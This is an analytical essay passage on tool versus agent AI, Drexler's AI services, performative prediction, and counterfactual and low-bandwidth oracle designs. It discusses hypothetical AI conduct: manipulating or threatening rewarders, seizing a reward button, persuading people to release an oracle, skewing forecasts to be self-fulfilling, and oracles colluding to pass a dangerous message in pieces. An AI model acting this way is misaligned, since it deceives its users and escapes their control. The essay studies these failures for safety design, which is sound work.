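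A user who wants to cure cancer cannot point to the cancer in AIXI's model. She can only ask for certain observations, such as reports of falling death rates, and a policy of falsifying the reports might produce the same observations. According to Yudkowsky, nobody had solved the problem of writing down a goal about the outside world without knowing in advance how the system would represent that world. He wanted to start with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The goal would be to make gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a system that would act to make gliders exist rather than just produce the signals that normally come from them.

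He also objected to the printing step, because he doubted that a program with superhuman, alien methods of planning could tell people what to do without reasoning about which statements they would understand. He accepted that someone might build an oracle whose thoughts people could read, or could translate by a procedure that doesn't reason about the reader, but he thought this would be hard, and impossible with AIXI.

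Karnofsky replied that programmers had solved such problems many times. He would not understand a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but the program predicts real journeys from limited inputs and shows them clearly. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a brain. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to improve the company's film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for that purpose, but neither man had checked. Yudkowsky planned to keep parts of his Friendly AI understandable to its programmers and expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

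Another commenter defended AIXI. Its models are programs, which people can read, and although the shortest ones would probably be obscure, programmers could reject any they couldn't understand. AIXI can also produce samples of the observations it expects. Given the whole of Wikipedia, it could show what Wikipedia might contain after a policy was carried out. These samples would make inspection much easier, but they would not completely solve the problem, because a policy could lead to an article about a cure for cancer either by producing the cure or by editing Wikipedia.

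Yudkowsky showed that one exact specification, based on AIXI, could not express what its user wanted. This supports his warning about trusting English descriptions, but it doesn't prove that every specification will fail. Karnofsky said he used AIXI only for clarity and did not think it a promising path, and Yudkowsky agreed that other designs wouldn't necessarily share its difficulties.

Yudkowsky had written that Hutter, after talking to people from the Institute, realized that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. A commenter who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this and reported his answer: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky suggested that Hutter had probably forgotten, admitted that his own memory might be wrong, and proposed a recorded discussion. Another commenter found a passage in Hutter's book where he warns that sufficiently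 intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. Hutter also suggests there that AIXI would probably resist tampering with its own reward, since tampering would be unlikely to help it survive. He had evidently recognized the danger, but Yudkowsky's account is not good evidence that he thought disaster was certain.

In a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners, systems trained to do what a person would do, would probably not cause human extinction. They also rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner. If they are right, the premise about criteria has an important exception. The criterion "What would a person say here?" can rank answers to any question, and it gives a reply no credit for its effect on the reader. The system could still repeat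 human mistakes and lies, and it is unclear how far imitation could take it beyond human ability. So all the known criteria may have faults, but the faults of this one may not be catastrophic.

### Leaving out the last step

On this argument, a user's ability to refuse a plan is not enough. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 LessWrong post, adds that for many goals, the plan a tool would rate highest is to turn the tool into an agent. In the driver's case, emailing the chair scored 0.95. Giving the program her password, so that it can negotiate with the chair and rearrange her whole morning, might score 0.98. The program would then recommend that she hand over her mailbox, although nobody designed it to seek control.

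Karnofsky had already accepted that his system might suggest rewriting itself or building another AGI, but he thought this harmless as long as it could not carry out the suggestion. That is right if the user understands what she is agreeing to and the system has not worded the suggestion to win her over. The disease example shows how a badly chosen criterion could remove both protections. They may still work in a system without that fault, and a person who sees a plan to kill everybody can still decline it.

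Yudkowsky admitted that he had not made much progress in describing precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. A comment quoted in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* sides with him, arguing that badly shaped mathematics remains badly shaped whether people call it a tool or an agent, but does not completely deny that tools might be safer. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that leaving out an "execute" instruction is not enough to make a general system safe. It also makes it plausible that a powerful tool could do great harm through its advice, but does not show how likely this is or that an agent would be no worse.

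People may also choose to keep the step in. Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's impression that software normally makes suggestions and waits. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without their owners' approval. He thought people notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the much larger number that don't. He also listed prominent AI researchers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had not seen tools as the obvious solution. A commenter replied that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins did consider tools the most likely approach. Yudkowsky's points weaken the claim that people build tools by default, but they don't address whether a tool would be safe.

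A commenter called Vaniver raised a different objection, that Yudkowsky was still describing an agent. He agreed that nobody should trust a black box that turned English requests into plans. But he saw Karnofsky's program as only the optimization step, and wanted to know what data and what set of alternatives it would be given. If the program is given a road map and a list of roads, its criterion has very little to cover. The argument that open questions require an open-ended criterion depends on the assumption that one all-purpose algorithm must answer everything. Vaniver preferred a collection of narrow programs, each good at particular questions, with one more program to decide which of them to call and another to select the answers shown to the user.

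## The case for building a general system from narrow tools

Vaniver had in mind a composed system, made of separate components that pass results to one another. A program called the router decides which tools to call, and another called the selector chooses which answers to show. Because the system has many parts, it can cover many kinds of question without any single part having to cover them all.

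Other readers objected that Karnofsky had meant something more general. One said it made no sense to "propose" narrow AI, since plenty already existed and nobody was suggesting that people stop making it. Vaniver answered that the danger depends on how people get to a general system. He thought a single piece of code, written by one team, that could solve any problem would be incredibly dangerous, though also incredibly hard to achieve. Alternatively, thousands of teams could write thousands of narrow programs that connect to one another, with people at various points among them. He thought such a collection could still help with very broad problems, including threats to human survival.

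### The advantages of a narrow tool

A programmer builds such a tool by reducing a small part of the world to a network, marking a starting point and a goal, and running a search method such as A\*. Vaniver admitted that it is hard to reduce the world to a network and to decide which outcomes are better. But when the domain is small, people can compare the network with what it represents, and do trial runs and simulations until they trust the tool's model enough to let it control something. A program that plans where to put products on a shop's shelves can also do its job without modeling people or working out how its plan will change the wider world.

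Such a tool can still go wrong, because its network may be inaccurate or its search method clumsy. Another commenter noted that when his GPS fails, he only gets lost. Keeping the tool this safe limits what people can ask it. Vaniver would use AI to arrange shelves but not to plan a company's strategy, at least until people had developed it enough to trust it with that.

He said less about why thousands of connected programs would be safe together. He expected such a system to be "difficult to implement if its reach exceeds its grasp", which seems to mean that an overambitious system would simply fail to work. That is plausible when a tool is missing, since the question then goes unanswered, but less so when one tool misinterprets another's output.

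### One medical question

Suppose a woman types, "I've had a cough and a fever for four days, and I'm on a blood thinner. What should I take?" Five components, each with its own scope, handle her question.

| Component | Questions accepted | Form of answer | Data and actions | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Any sentence a patient types | Names of tools, with a completed form for each | The sentence and the list of tools; can call them | How likely the chosen tools are to answer the question |
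| Diagnosis tool | Symptoms from a fixed list | A probability for each illness on a fixed list | Records of past patients | Accuracy on cases with a known diagnosis |
| Treatment tool | One illness | Drugs, with the share of patients each one cures | Results of clinical trials | Share of patients cured |
| Interaction checker | Two drugs | "None", "moderate" or "severe" | A table of known interactions | Agreement with the table |
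| Selector | The other tools' answers | A recommendation on the screen | Those answers; can display them | Best chance of a cure, excluding severe interactions |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the diagnosis tool gives a 70% chance of a bacterial infection and a 30% chance of a virus. The treatment tool estimates that drug A cures 90% of these bacterial infections and drug B cures 80%. Neither drug affects a virus, so drug A has a 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% chance of curing her and drug B a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance. The interaction checker returns "severe" for drug A with her blood thinner and "none" for drug B, so the selector rules out drug A and recommends drug B.

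Doctors can check the narrow tools one at a time. A pharmacist can read the interaction table line by line. A hospital can run the diagnosis tool on thousands of old cases and see whether about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of bacterial infection had one. Like the route planner, none of these tools contains anything about how the user will react to the advice.

### Where general understanding comes back in

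The router is harder to keep narrow. Suppose the woman describes her blood thinner only as "the little pink pill my cardiologist gave me". A router that looks for drug names finds none, so it doesn't call the interaction checker, and the selector recommends drug A. The advice is dangerous even though every tool that ran worked correctly. To avoid this, the router needs the information that cardiologists often prescribe blood thinners and that a blood thinner affects the choice of other drugs, and it has to prompt her to identify the pill. If she asks whether she can fly to her sister's wedding on Saturday, it also has to relate her illness to air travel, the other guests and how much she would mind missing the wedding.

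The selector has difficulty when the answers conflict. Suppose the interaction with drug A is only moderate but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, while the drug's cure rate is seven percentage points higher. The treatment tool ranks drugs by cures and the interaction checker only looks up a table, so neither can weigh bleeding against cures. A hospital can write a rule for these two drugs, but not for everything a patient might care about. For open questions, the selector therefore needs an open-ended criterion. If its designers choose patient satisfaction, they reintroduce the fault that Yudkowsky described, because the selector decides what she reads.

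Somebody also has to write the tools. Vaniver thought an AI that wrote them would be wonderful, but he conceded that it would need general intelligence because it would first have to understand the questions. He saw this as an oracle in a box and considered it both difficult and dangerous. He didn't concede the same about the router or the selector, although they must also deal with questions nobody foresaw.

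People can do these jobs instead. A doctor who reads the woman's message, orders tests and weighs the results acts as router and selector, and Vaniver's system did include people. With a doctor in these roles, the system could handle unusual questions, but the doctor would supply the general understanding, and the system could answer only as many patients as the doctor had time for.

### Drexler's services

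K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the idea much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of services that together can do any task. Rohin Shah (2019), in a LessWrong summary of the same name, defined a service as an AI system for a particular task, with bounds on what it delivers, what resources it uses and how long it takes.

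Vaniver limited what a tool's model of the world contains, whereas Drexler limits the task and allows the model to be as broad as the task requires. His main example is a translator, which receives one text, produces another, and then stops. It would translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and chemistry. Drexler argues that even superhuman knowledge would not lead it to scheme, because effective training for quality and efficiency would direct all its computation toward the translation. Limiting the task lets a system be very capable without accepting every kind of request, but it gives up one advantage of Vaniver's approach, because nobody can check a model of psychology, history and chemistry the way a pharmacist checks a table.

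Drexler's services also include the job that Vaniver thought required general intelligence, which is developing new services. He divides it into smaller jobs such as interpreting requests, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, building and testing systems, and upgrading them after people have used them. A separate service could do each of these and call on narrower ones. If no existing service could answer the woman's question about the wedding, the development services would try to build one that could. For Drexler, the general ability lies in the coordinated pool of services, and no single component needs to have it.

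Drexler argues that AI can take over its own development. He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate every human task bit by bit, which would include the tasks people still do in AI research. The conclusion follows, but he has already assumed that AI will eventually be able to do everything people do. The argument doesn't show whether a collection of bounded services could do all of it. To support that claim, he relies mainly on the experience of software engineers and large organizations, which handle complex work by dividing it among specialists and coordinating them.

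In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little past data to train it on, and a narrow method could easily miss what is new about the technology. A general reasoner might be able to make the prediction, but it could then also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he couldn't say in detail how such a service would work. He was extrapolating from the way AI had kept taking on more complex tasks, one domain at a time.

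Drexler proposes a more concrete design for the router. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A computer can represent positions in this space as lists of numbers and match a request to the nearest service. For example, suppose the first number measures how medical something is and the second how much it involves translation. A request to translate a doctor's letter might be (0.6, 0.8), while the diagnosis tool is at (1, 0) and a translator at (0, 1). The computer scores each service by multiplying its numbers by the corresponding numbers for the request and adding the results. The diagnosis tool scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 and the translator scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the request goes to the translator.

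Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers for each item. Drexler cites a search method that finds the 100 nearest items among more than ten million within milliseconds, on one processor. So a router could be fast even with an enormous number of services. But it can find the right service only if some component has already turned the request into the right numbers. For the woman's message, that component would have to recognize that a pink pill from a cardiologist might be a blood thinner.

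When no existing service covers a request, a slower layer of systems would learn the new task on demand. Another layer of research systems, which would be slower still and use more resources, would search for new training methods and data. Some of the products might be agents, such as a self-driving car, but Drexler treats agents as optional because the development services can improve AI without an agent in charge. He concludes that a well-integrated and extensible collection of services would itself be general AI, and would differ from the usual picture mainly in having no single agent at the center.

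### Splitting a question into small ones

All this depends on whether designers can divide useful work into separate pieces. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson described the argument of Drexler's report as one about how lumpy tasks are. If most valuable tasks are small or divide into small ones, many limited services can do them, but a task that comes only as one large lump needs a system large enough to do all of it.

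Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and others have studied a similar question under the name factored cognition. They ask whether assistants who each have little time and see only a small part of a problem can together answer a question that none could answer alone. The assistant who receives the hard question writes several easier ones and passes them on. The next assistants may split those again, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Each assistant who split a question then combines the answers and returns the result to whoever asked it.

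If everybody asks three questions and the splitting goes five levels deep, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 questions. Christiano proposed a method called iterated amplification, which trains AI on trees like this. A model learns to produce the answers a whole tree would give, and copies of the model then act as the assistants in a new tree, which should be able to answer harder questions. Shah thought Drexler's services would do something similar without central planning, in trees only one or two levels deep.

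Unlike Vaniver's narrow tools, the assistants can be people who understand a wide range of subjects but have only a few minutes and a small piece of the problem. Success would therefore show that hard questions can be split, which a system of narrow tools also requires, but not that narrow tools could do the splitting.

Large trees are also fragile. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. All 364 answers will then be right only 2.6% of the time. If five assistants answer each question and the majority decides, the figure rises to about 99.6%. Tomas Pueyo, in *Uncharted Territories*, describes a paper in which an older, cheaper version of ChatGPT reportedly used tiny steps and voting to complete a million-step task without an error. Voting helps much less when the assistants tend to make the same mistake. It also can't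 fix a bad split, because all five assistants may correctly answer the wrong question.

It is easy to split a question badly. The dataset paper *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) uses the question in its title as an example. A good split asks when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then compares the dates. The more obvious split asks which items Aristotle used and checks for a laptop, but nobody can list everything he used. Some of the people who wrote splits for the dataset chose the obvious kind. To help them, the researchers showed them the facts that each question's writer had relied on, and asked them to name a Wikipedia page where they expected to find the answer to each step. Splitting a question well requires already knowing roughly what kind of evidence would settle it.

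Experiments with language models suggest that splitting a question into parts helps with some kinds of question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a method in which a model breaks a question into subquestions, then answers each one separately without seeing the original question. If a subquestion depends on earlier ones, the model fills in those answers first. The researchers expected this to reduce bias, because a model that cannot see a leading question cannot adjust its intermediate answers to fit that question. They acknowledged that the model could still ignore inconvenient answers when it combined them.

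*Researchy Questions* (2024) compared this method of answering separate subquestions with answering directly and with working through the steps in a single response. Separate subquestions scored highest on questions that need long answers, especially those about complex processes. Both ways of working in steps also beat direct answers on short questions that require several facts. An automated judge scored the long answers, so those scores are weaker evidence than an expert's assessment would be.

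*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a system closer to Vaniver's, with people among the components. The general model GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and estimated its confidence in its own answer to each. It passed the subtasks below 80% confidence, which were 20% of the total, to people. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard expert questions, this was the only arrangement in the experiment that got any questions right. It got two, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles. In both cases, splitting the question gave people something they could look up. The researchers concluded that the method helps with very hard questions if people can resolve each subtask by searching.

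Composition can let a group of limited assistants do more than any one of them could alone. But in all three experiments with language models, a general model split the questions and combined the answers, so the experiments don't show that narrow parts can form a general system without a general model.

### Whether services can compete with a unified system

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, doubted that many complex tasks split so neatly. He used his own essay as an example. Writing it required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how a single service that did all the understanding would pass the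 result to another that wrote the essay.

Ngo accepted that a general AI might have parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does and how the parts connect. His reason was that people don't know in enough detail how the best thinking works. He expected such a design to lose to a system that learned its own internal organization. As evidence, he cited end-to-end training, in which a single system learns a whole job from input to output. This method was already beating hand-designed stages on fairly simple tasks. He added that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one too.

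Ngo also noted that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a medical service, a legal service and a travel service all need language and common sense, building one system for all three may be more efficient. A system that could pick up new jobs as quickly as people do, without retraining, would be more efficient still. Whatever combines the services for unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for a very long time. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build this overseer out of bounded services as well, which raises the same question about how well those services would compete.

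Drexler answered objections like these in his report and in emails to Shah, who shared many of Ngo's doubts. He thought a unified agent seemed simpler only because people pictured it as an opaque box. If an agent can combine its knowledge of chemistry and engineering, it must have some mechanism for doing so, and designers could use the same mechanism to connect separate services. He expected few direct links between fields such as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning. He also argued that a broad set of abilities involves many different inputs and outputs, so developers cannot train them all as one end-to-end task.

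The point about mechanisms is a good reply to anyone who thinks services could never be general, but it is less effective against Ngo's claim about competition. Services that exchange learned signals may work better together, but Shah pointed out that this would make them harder for people to understand or tell apart. He agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations. On any particular task, though, he expected an integrated system to do better once it had enough data, computing power and capacity. Structured systems would be the first to do the hardest tasks, and integrated ones would later replace them while engineers moved on to something harder.

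Part of this disagreement can be tested. One commenter suggested connecting the inner layers of two networks that do seemingly unrelated jobs, such as playing Mario and translating Greek. If training strengthened the connections, the jobs would have more in common than they appear to.

Broad goals remained a problem for the services model. Drexler would divide the tasks of medical research among many systems, with people overseeing them. But the review *Drexler on AI Risk* reports difficulty working out clearly how the services would handle an example about cancer.

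### The record since 2019

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the premise that AIs much less general than people had thought necessary had solved several of the field's grand challenges. But general language models have since taken over much of the work that developers once gave to separate systems for translating, summarizing or answering questions.

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's report but thought it had neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood the report to mean that people would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post went further, arguing that AI was moving toward one huge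 unified system and that GPT-4 was already more unified than readers of Drexler would have expected. The success of foundation models supports Ngo's point about shared faculties, at least for work that involves language.

The services model is consistent with some of this. A contributor to the discussion *EY seems to have interpreted AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence* argued that this view predicts poor returns from systems that do every task, but not from general building blocks. On that reading, a foundation model is a building block from which companies make many services. But a medical service built this way also contains knowledge of law, persuasion and programming. Even if its task is narrow, it has a far broader model of the world than the tools Vaniver wanted people to check.

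GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a router that, unlike Vaniver's, chose between two general models, one faster and one that spent longer reasoning. If this router makes a poor choice, the woman may get a less careful answer, but either model can still read her whole message and ask about the pink pill. In Vaniver's system, a poor choice of tools can leave out the interaction checker. GPT-5 shows that routers are commercially useful, but its ability to answer open questions comes mainly from the models behind the router.

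Drexler thinks developments have supported his view. In January 2025 he argued in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, that people can use systems smarter than themselves without trusting them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later review of two years of these essays, describes how he would organize such systems. Several models propose competing plans, and people choose among the plans with help from AI critics. Specialized systems then carry out bounded tasks with a fixed budget and authority, while others assess the results so that people can revise the plan. He notes that systems with several components have become dominant, that coordinating them has become a central problem, and that most systems called agents follow workflows for particular tasks.

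That fairly describes how developers now arrange their systems, but it is weaker evidence that narrow components produce general ability, because many of the components are themselves general models. The textbook chapter *AGI Systems* likewise treats general intelligence as mainly a problem of integrating specialized components, but it requires the whole system to work in any domain without task-specific tuning. Something in the system still has to recognize what an unfamiliar task requires. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, also says that Drexler has not explored in much depth when people might still want agents.

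Drexler's later work does suggest a way to recover part of what Vaniver wanted. He expects developers to move knowledge out of the models and into separate stores that people can update, which might make at least that part easier to check. Designers can also limit what a general component can output. A general model acting as the router could understand the woman's message but be able to return only tool names and completed forms. It would have enough knowledge to choose a form that requests the name of the pink pill, but it couldn't write free text to persuade her to take anything.

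## Predictions that change what they predict

Limiting a component to tool names and completed forms stops it from arguing with anyone, but even a single number can influence the people who read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank cannot pay them all. If the forecast is high, readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Researchers call this performative prediction. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, the name comes from "performative utterance", the philosophers' term for a sentence that performs an action when someone says it, such as "I promise".

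The bank example is a good test of Yudkowsky's argument because its criterion, that the forecast should be accurate, is easy to state exactly. In the disease example, the deadly forecast ranked first for accuracy. The bank example shows when this happens, how bad it can get, and which repairs help.

### Why accuracy normally rewards honesty

A scoring rule grades a forecast by comparing it with what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

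The squared gap used in the disease example, known as the quadratic rule, is strictly proper. If the real chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss, or average squared gap, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when p equals q. The other term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the chance is even and zero when the outcome is certain. If the real chance is 40%, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.24, and a report of 50% has an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. When the forecast has no effect on the event, the forecaster cannot change the 0.24, so the only way to minimize the expected loss is to report the real chance.

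Developers train language models with another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic one. It scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next.

### When readers react

Now suppose that a published forecast of p makes the chance of a run f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0 leaves a 30% chance, and a forecast of 100% raises it to 80%. Only a forecast of 60% is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the chance it produces, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty, because readers can then rely on the number they see.

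With f(p) in place of q, the expected loss becomes

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The squared terms cancel, and the loss falls steadily as the forecast rises.

| Forecast | Chance of a run once people read it | Penalty for misreporting | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

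A forecaster that minimizes this loss will announce that a run is certain. The false report adds 0.04 to the loss, but making the event more predictable reduces it by 0.08. Readers get a probability that is 20 percentage points too high, and a run is 20 points more likely than it would have been after the self-consistent forecast.

The same criterion can also make a run less likely. If f(p) were 0.2 + 0.5p, the loss would be 0.2 + 0.1p, and the best forecast would be 0. The chance of a run would then be 20%, half the 40% chance that the self-consistent forecast would produce. Whether the criterion protects a bank or ruins it depends only on which outcome is easier to predict.

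In the original version of the example, f is a curve with three self-consistent forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The quadratic loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast that keeps the bank open. The lowest loss, 0.054, again comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual chance of a run about 95%. The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, has a loss of 0.078.

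*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of whether people could safely use powerful language models as predictors, describes the general danger as a pull toward predictable worlds. It points out that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. Relying on people to refuse to go along with a forecast that leads to disaster only favors futures that look good to the people reading about them, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. People may also bring about a result that nobody wants. For example, each customer who believes a bank will fail is better off withdrawing her money, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

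### How far the best forecast strays

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem in these examples is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. When they drew f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast short of complete certainty had zero probability of being self-consistent.

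They also proved limits on the size of the error. With the quadratic rule and two possible outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the chance it produces is at most half the steepest slope of f. In the bank example, the slope is 0.5, so the gap can be at most 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.20. This limit is about as tight as it can be, because if the self-consistent forecast were just above 50% instead of 60%, the best-scoring forecast would still be 100% and the gap would be almost exactly 0.25.

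The error shrinks quickly when readers react less. With a slope of 0.2 and the same self-consistent forecast of 60%, the best-scoring forecast is about 63% and the resulting chance is about 61%, a difference few people would worry about. The problem is serious mainly for forecasts that many people act on, and a successful general oracle would produce such forecasts.

To see what happens with more outcomes, the researchers generated random linear functions for five outcomes and solved 948 of them. Errors above 5 to 10% were common. The simulation shows how the error depends on influence, but because the functions were invented, it doesn't measure how much influence real forecasts have.

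A better scoring rule would only partly fix this. For two outcomes, a strictly proper rule can make the gap as small as one likes, provided that the slope has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They proved that every rule with a small gap has this defect, and that for three outcomes no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

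*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes avoiding that result by scoring only an estimate of the misreporting, so the forecaster would gain nothing by making the event more predictable. In the bank example, the 60% forecast would then be best, with a penalty of zero.

The estimate is hard to make from one outcome, because nobody can tell from a single bank run whether its chance was 60% or 80%. Suppose instead that two similar banks get the same forecast p and have independent outcomes y and z, each 0 or 1. The average value of (p − y)(p − z) is then exactly the penalty for misreporting. This could work for forecasts about many similar banks or patients, but not for a question about a unique event.

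### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A designer can also keep an ordinary scoring rule but apply it only when the forecast could not have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, called such a system a counterfactual oracle. They assumed, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and that being released would bring it the highest possible reward.

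After the oracle chooses an answer, a machine usually switches it off with no reward and only then shows the answer to people. Occasionally, at random, the machine hides the answer instead, later compares it with what happened, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore gains only by choosing the answer that will score best if nobody reads it. It gains nothing by using its answer to trick people into releasing it, because it is rewarded only when the answer is hidden from them.

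Suppose the chance of a run is 40% if the newspaper publishes no forecast. When the forecast is hidden, reporting 40% has an expected loss of 0.24 and reporting 100% has an expected loss of 0.60, so the oracle reports 40%. When people read this forecast, the chance rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. The forecast is ten percentage points too low, but the oracle did not choose it to cause a run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the prediction, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of what the network predicted. For example, if a company would have earned 6 with nobody reading the prediction, and the network predicted 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when people read it. The network learned to predict perfectly what companies would earn if nobody read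 its predictions, so when people did read them, actual profits were always 30% higher than predicted.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because anyone who consults an oracle expects to read the answer. The objection is fair for a customer who wants to know whether to withdraw her money, but it is less convincing for warnings. A regulator deciding whether to support the bank needs to know how likely a run is if nobody intervenes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to use its predictions to keep those risks from materializing.

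Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a range. He worries less about an oracle's influence than about its freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers, which it could use to steer events. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly. In the bank example, the chance is 40% with no forecast. Announcing 40% would raise it to 50%, announcing 50% would raise it to 55%, and so on toward 60%, so the oracle would report "40 to 60%". Whichever number in that range a reader adopts, the resulting chance also lies within it. But the rule requires good predictions of how people would react to many answers that nobody has announced, and Heitzig leaves open how to get them.

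The counterfactual oracle also has practical drawbacks. It learns only from runs in which its answer is hidden, so if the machine hides one answer in a hundred, people must ask a hundred questions, on average, for each one the oracle learns from. The machine must also be able to check the answers without being open to manipulation. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, people have to be willing to test the treatment even when they never see the forecast.

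People also may not put the same question to a second oracle after the machine hides the first one's answer. The first oracle would account for this and predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. If that answer were 40%, the chance of a run would be 50%, so the first oracle would report 50%, which is no longer the chance of a run in a world without forecasts.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a later version of the design, which hides answers only inside the world model that the system uses for planning. A causal diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows why such designs remove the incentive. The diagram contains one world in which people read the answer and another in which nobody does, and the reward depends only on the second.

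Asking a language model to assume that nobody will read its answer is less reliable. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, people are so unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor that the model might infer something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI taking over. Publicly committing to ignore the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result would make an unread answer less strange, but the model might then infer that somebody had probably tampered with the generator.

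A harder problem is that other AI systems may work out the model's answer and tell people, so the answer would affect the world even if nobody read it directly. The paper therefore suggests asking only about worlds that contain no powerful AI, or about the past, which a forecast cannot change. Each restriction rules out many of the questions people most want to ask.

### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list that people have judged safe. In the strictest version, it can answer only "yes" or "no". Since people read every answer, the oracle can learn from every question. It also can't write a message that would persuade someone to release it.

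The oracle can still make its answers come true. Suppose the newspaper asks whether there will be a run and rewards the oracle for a correct answer. Without a forecast, "no" would be right 60% of the time. If readers treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as a forecast of 0%, "yes" comes true 80% of the time and "no" 70%. The oracle therefore says "yes" to improve its chance of a reward, even though "no" was the better answer before it spoke. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which reading the answer does not change which answer is best.

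People can use this design for some questions that are hard to score. For example, to find out which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, they could fund the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Judges could make that comparison entirely subjectively, which partly handles the problem of a criterion that nobody can write down. But the oracle would then gain by choosing a project that impresses the judges, whether or not it is the better one.

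The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose people trust any five-bit message, which can pick out one of 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second, but if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

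### A separate forecast for each action

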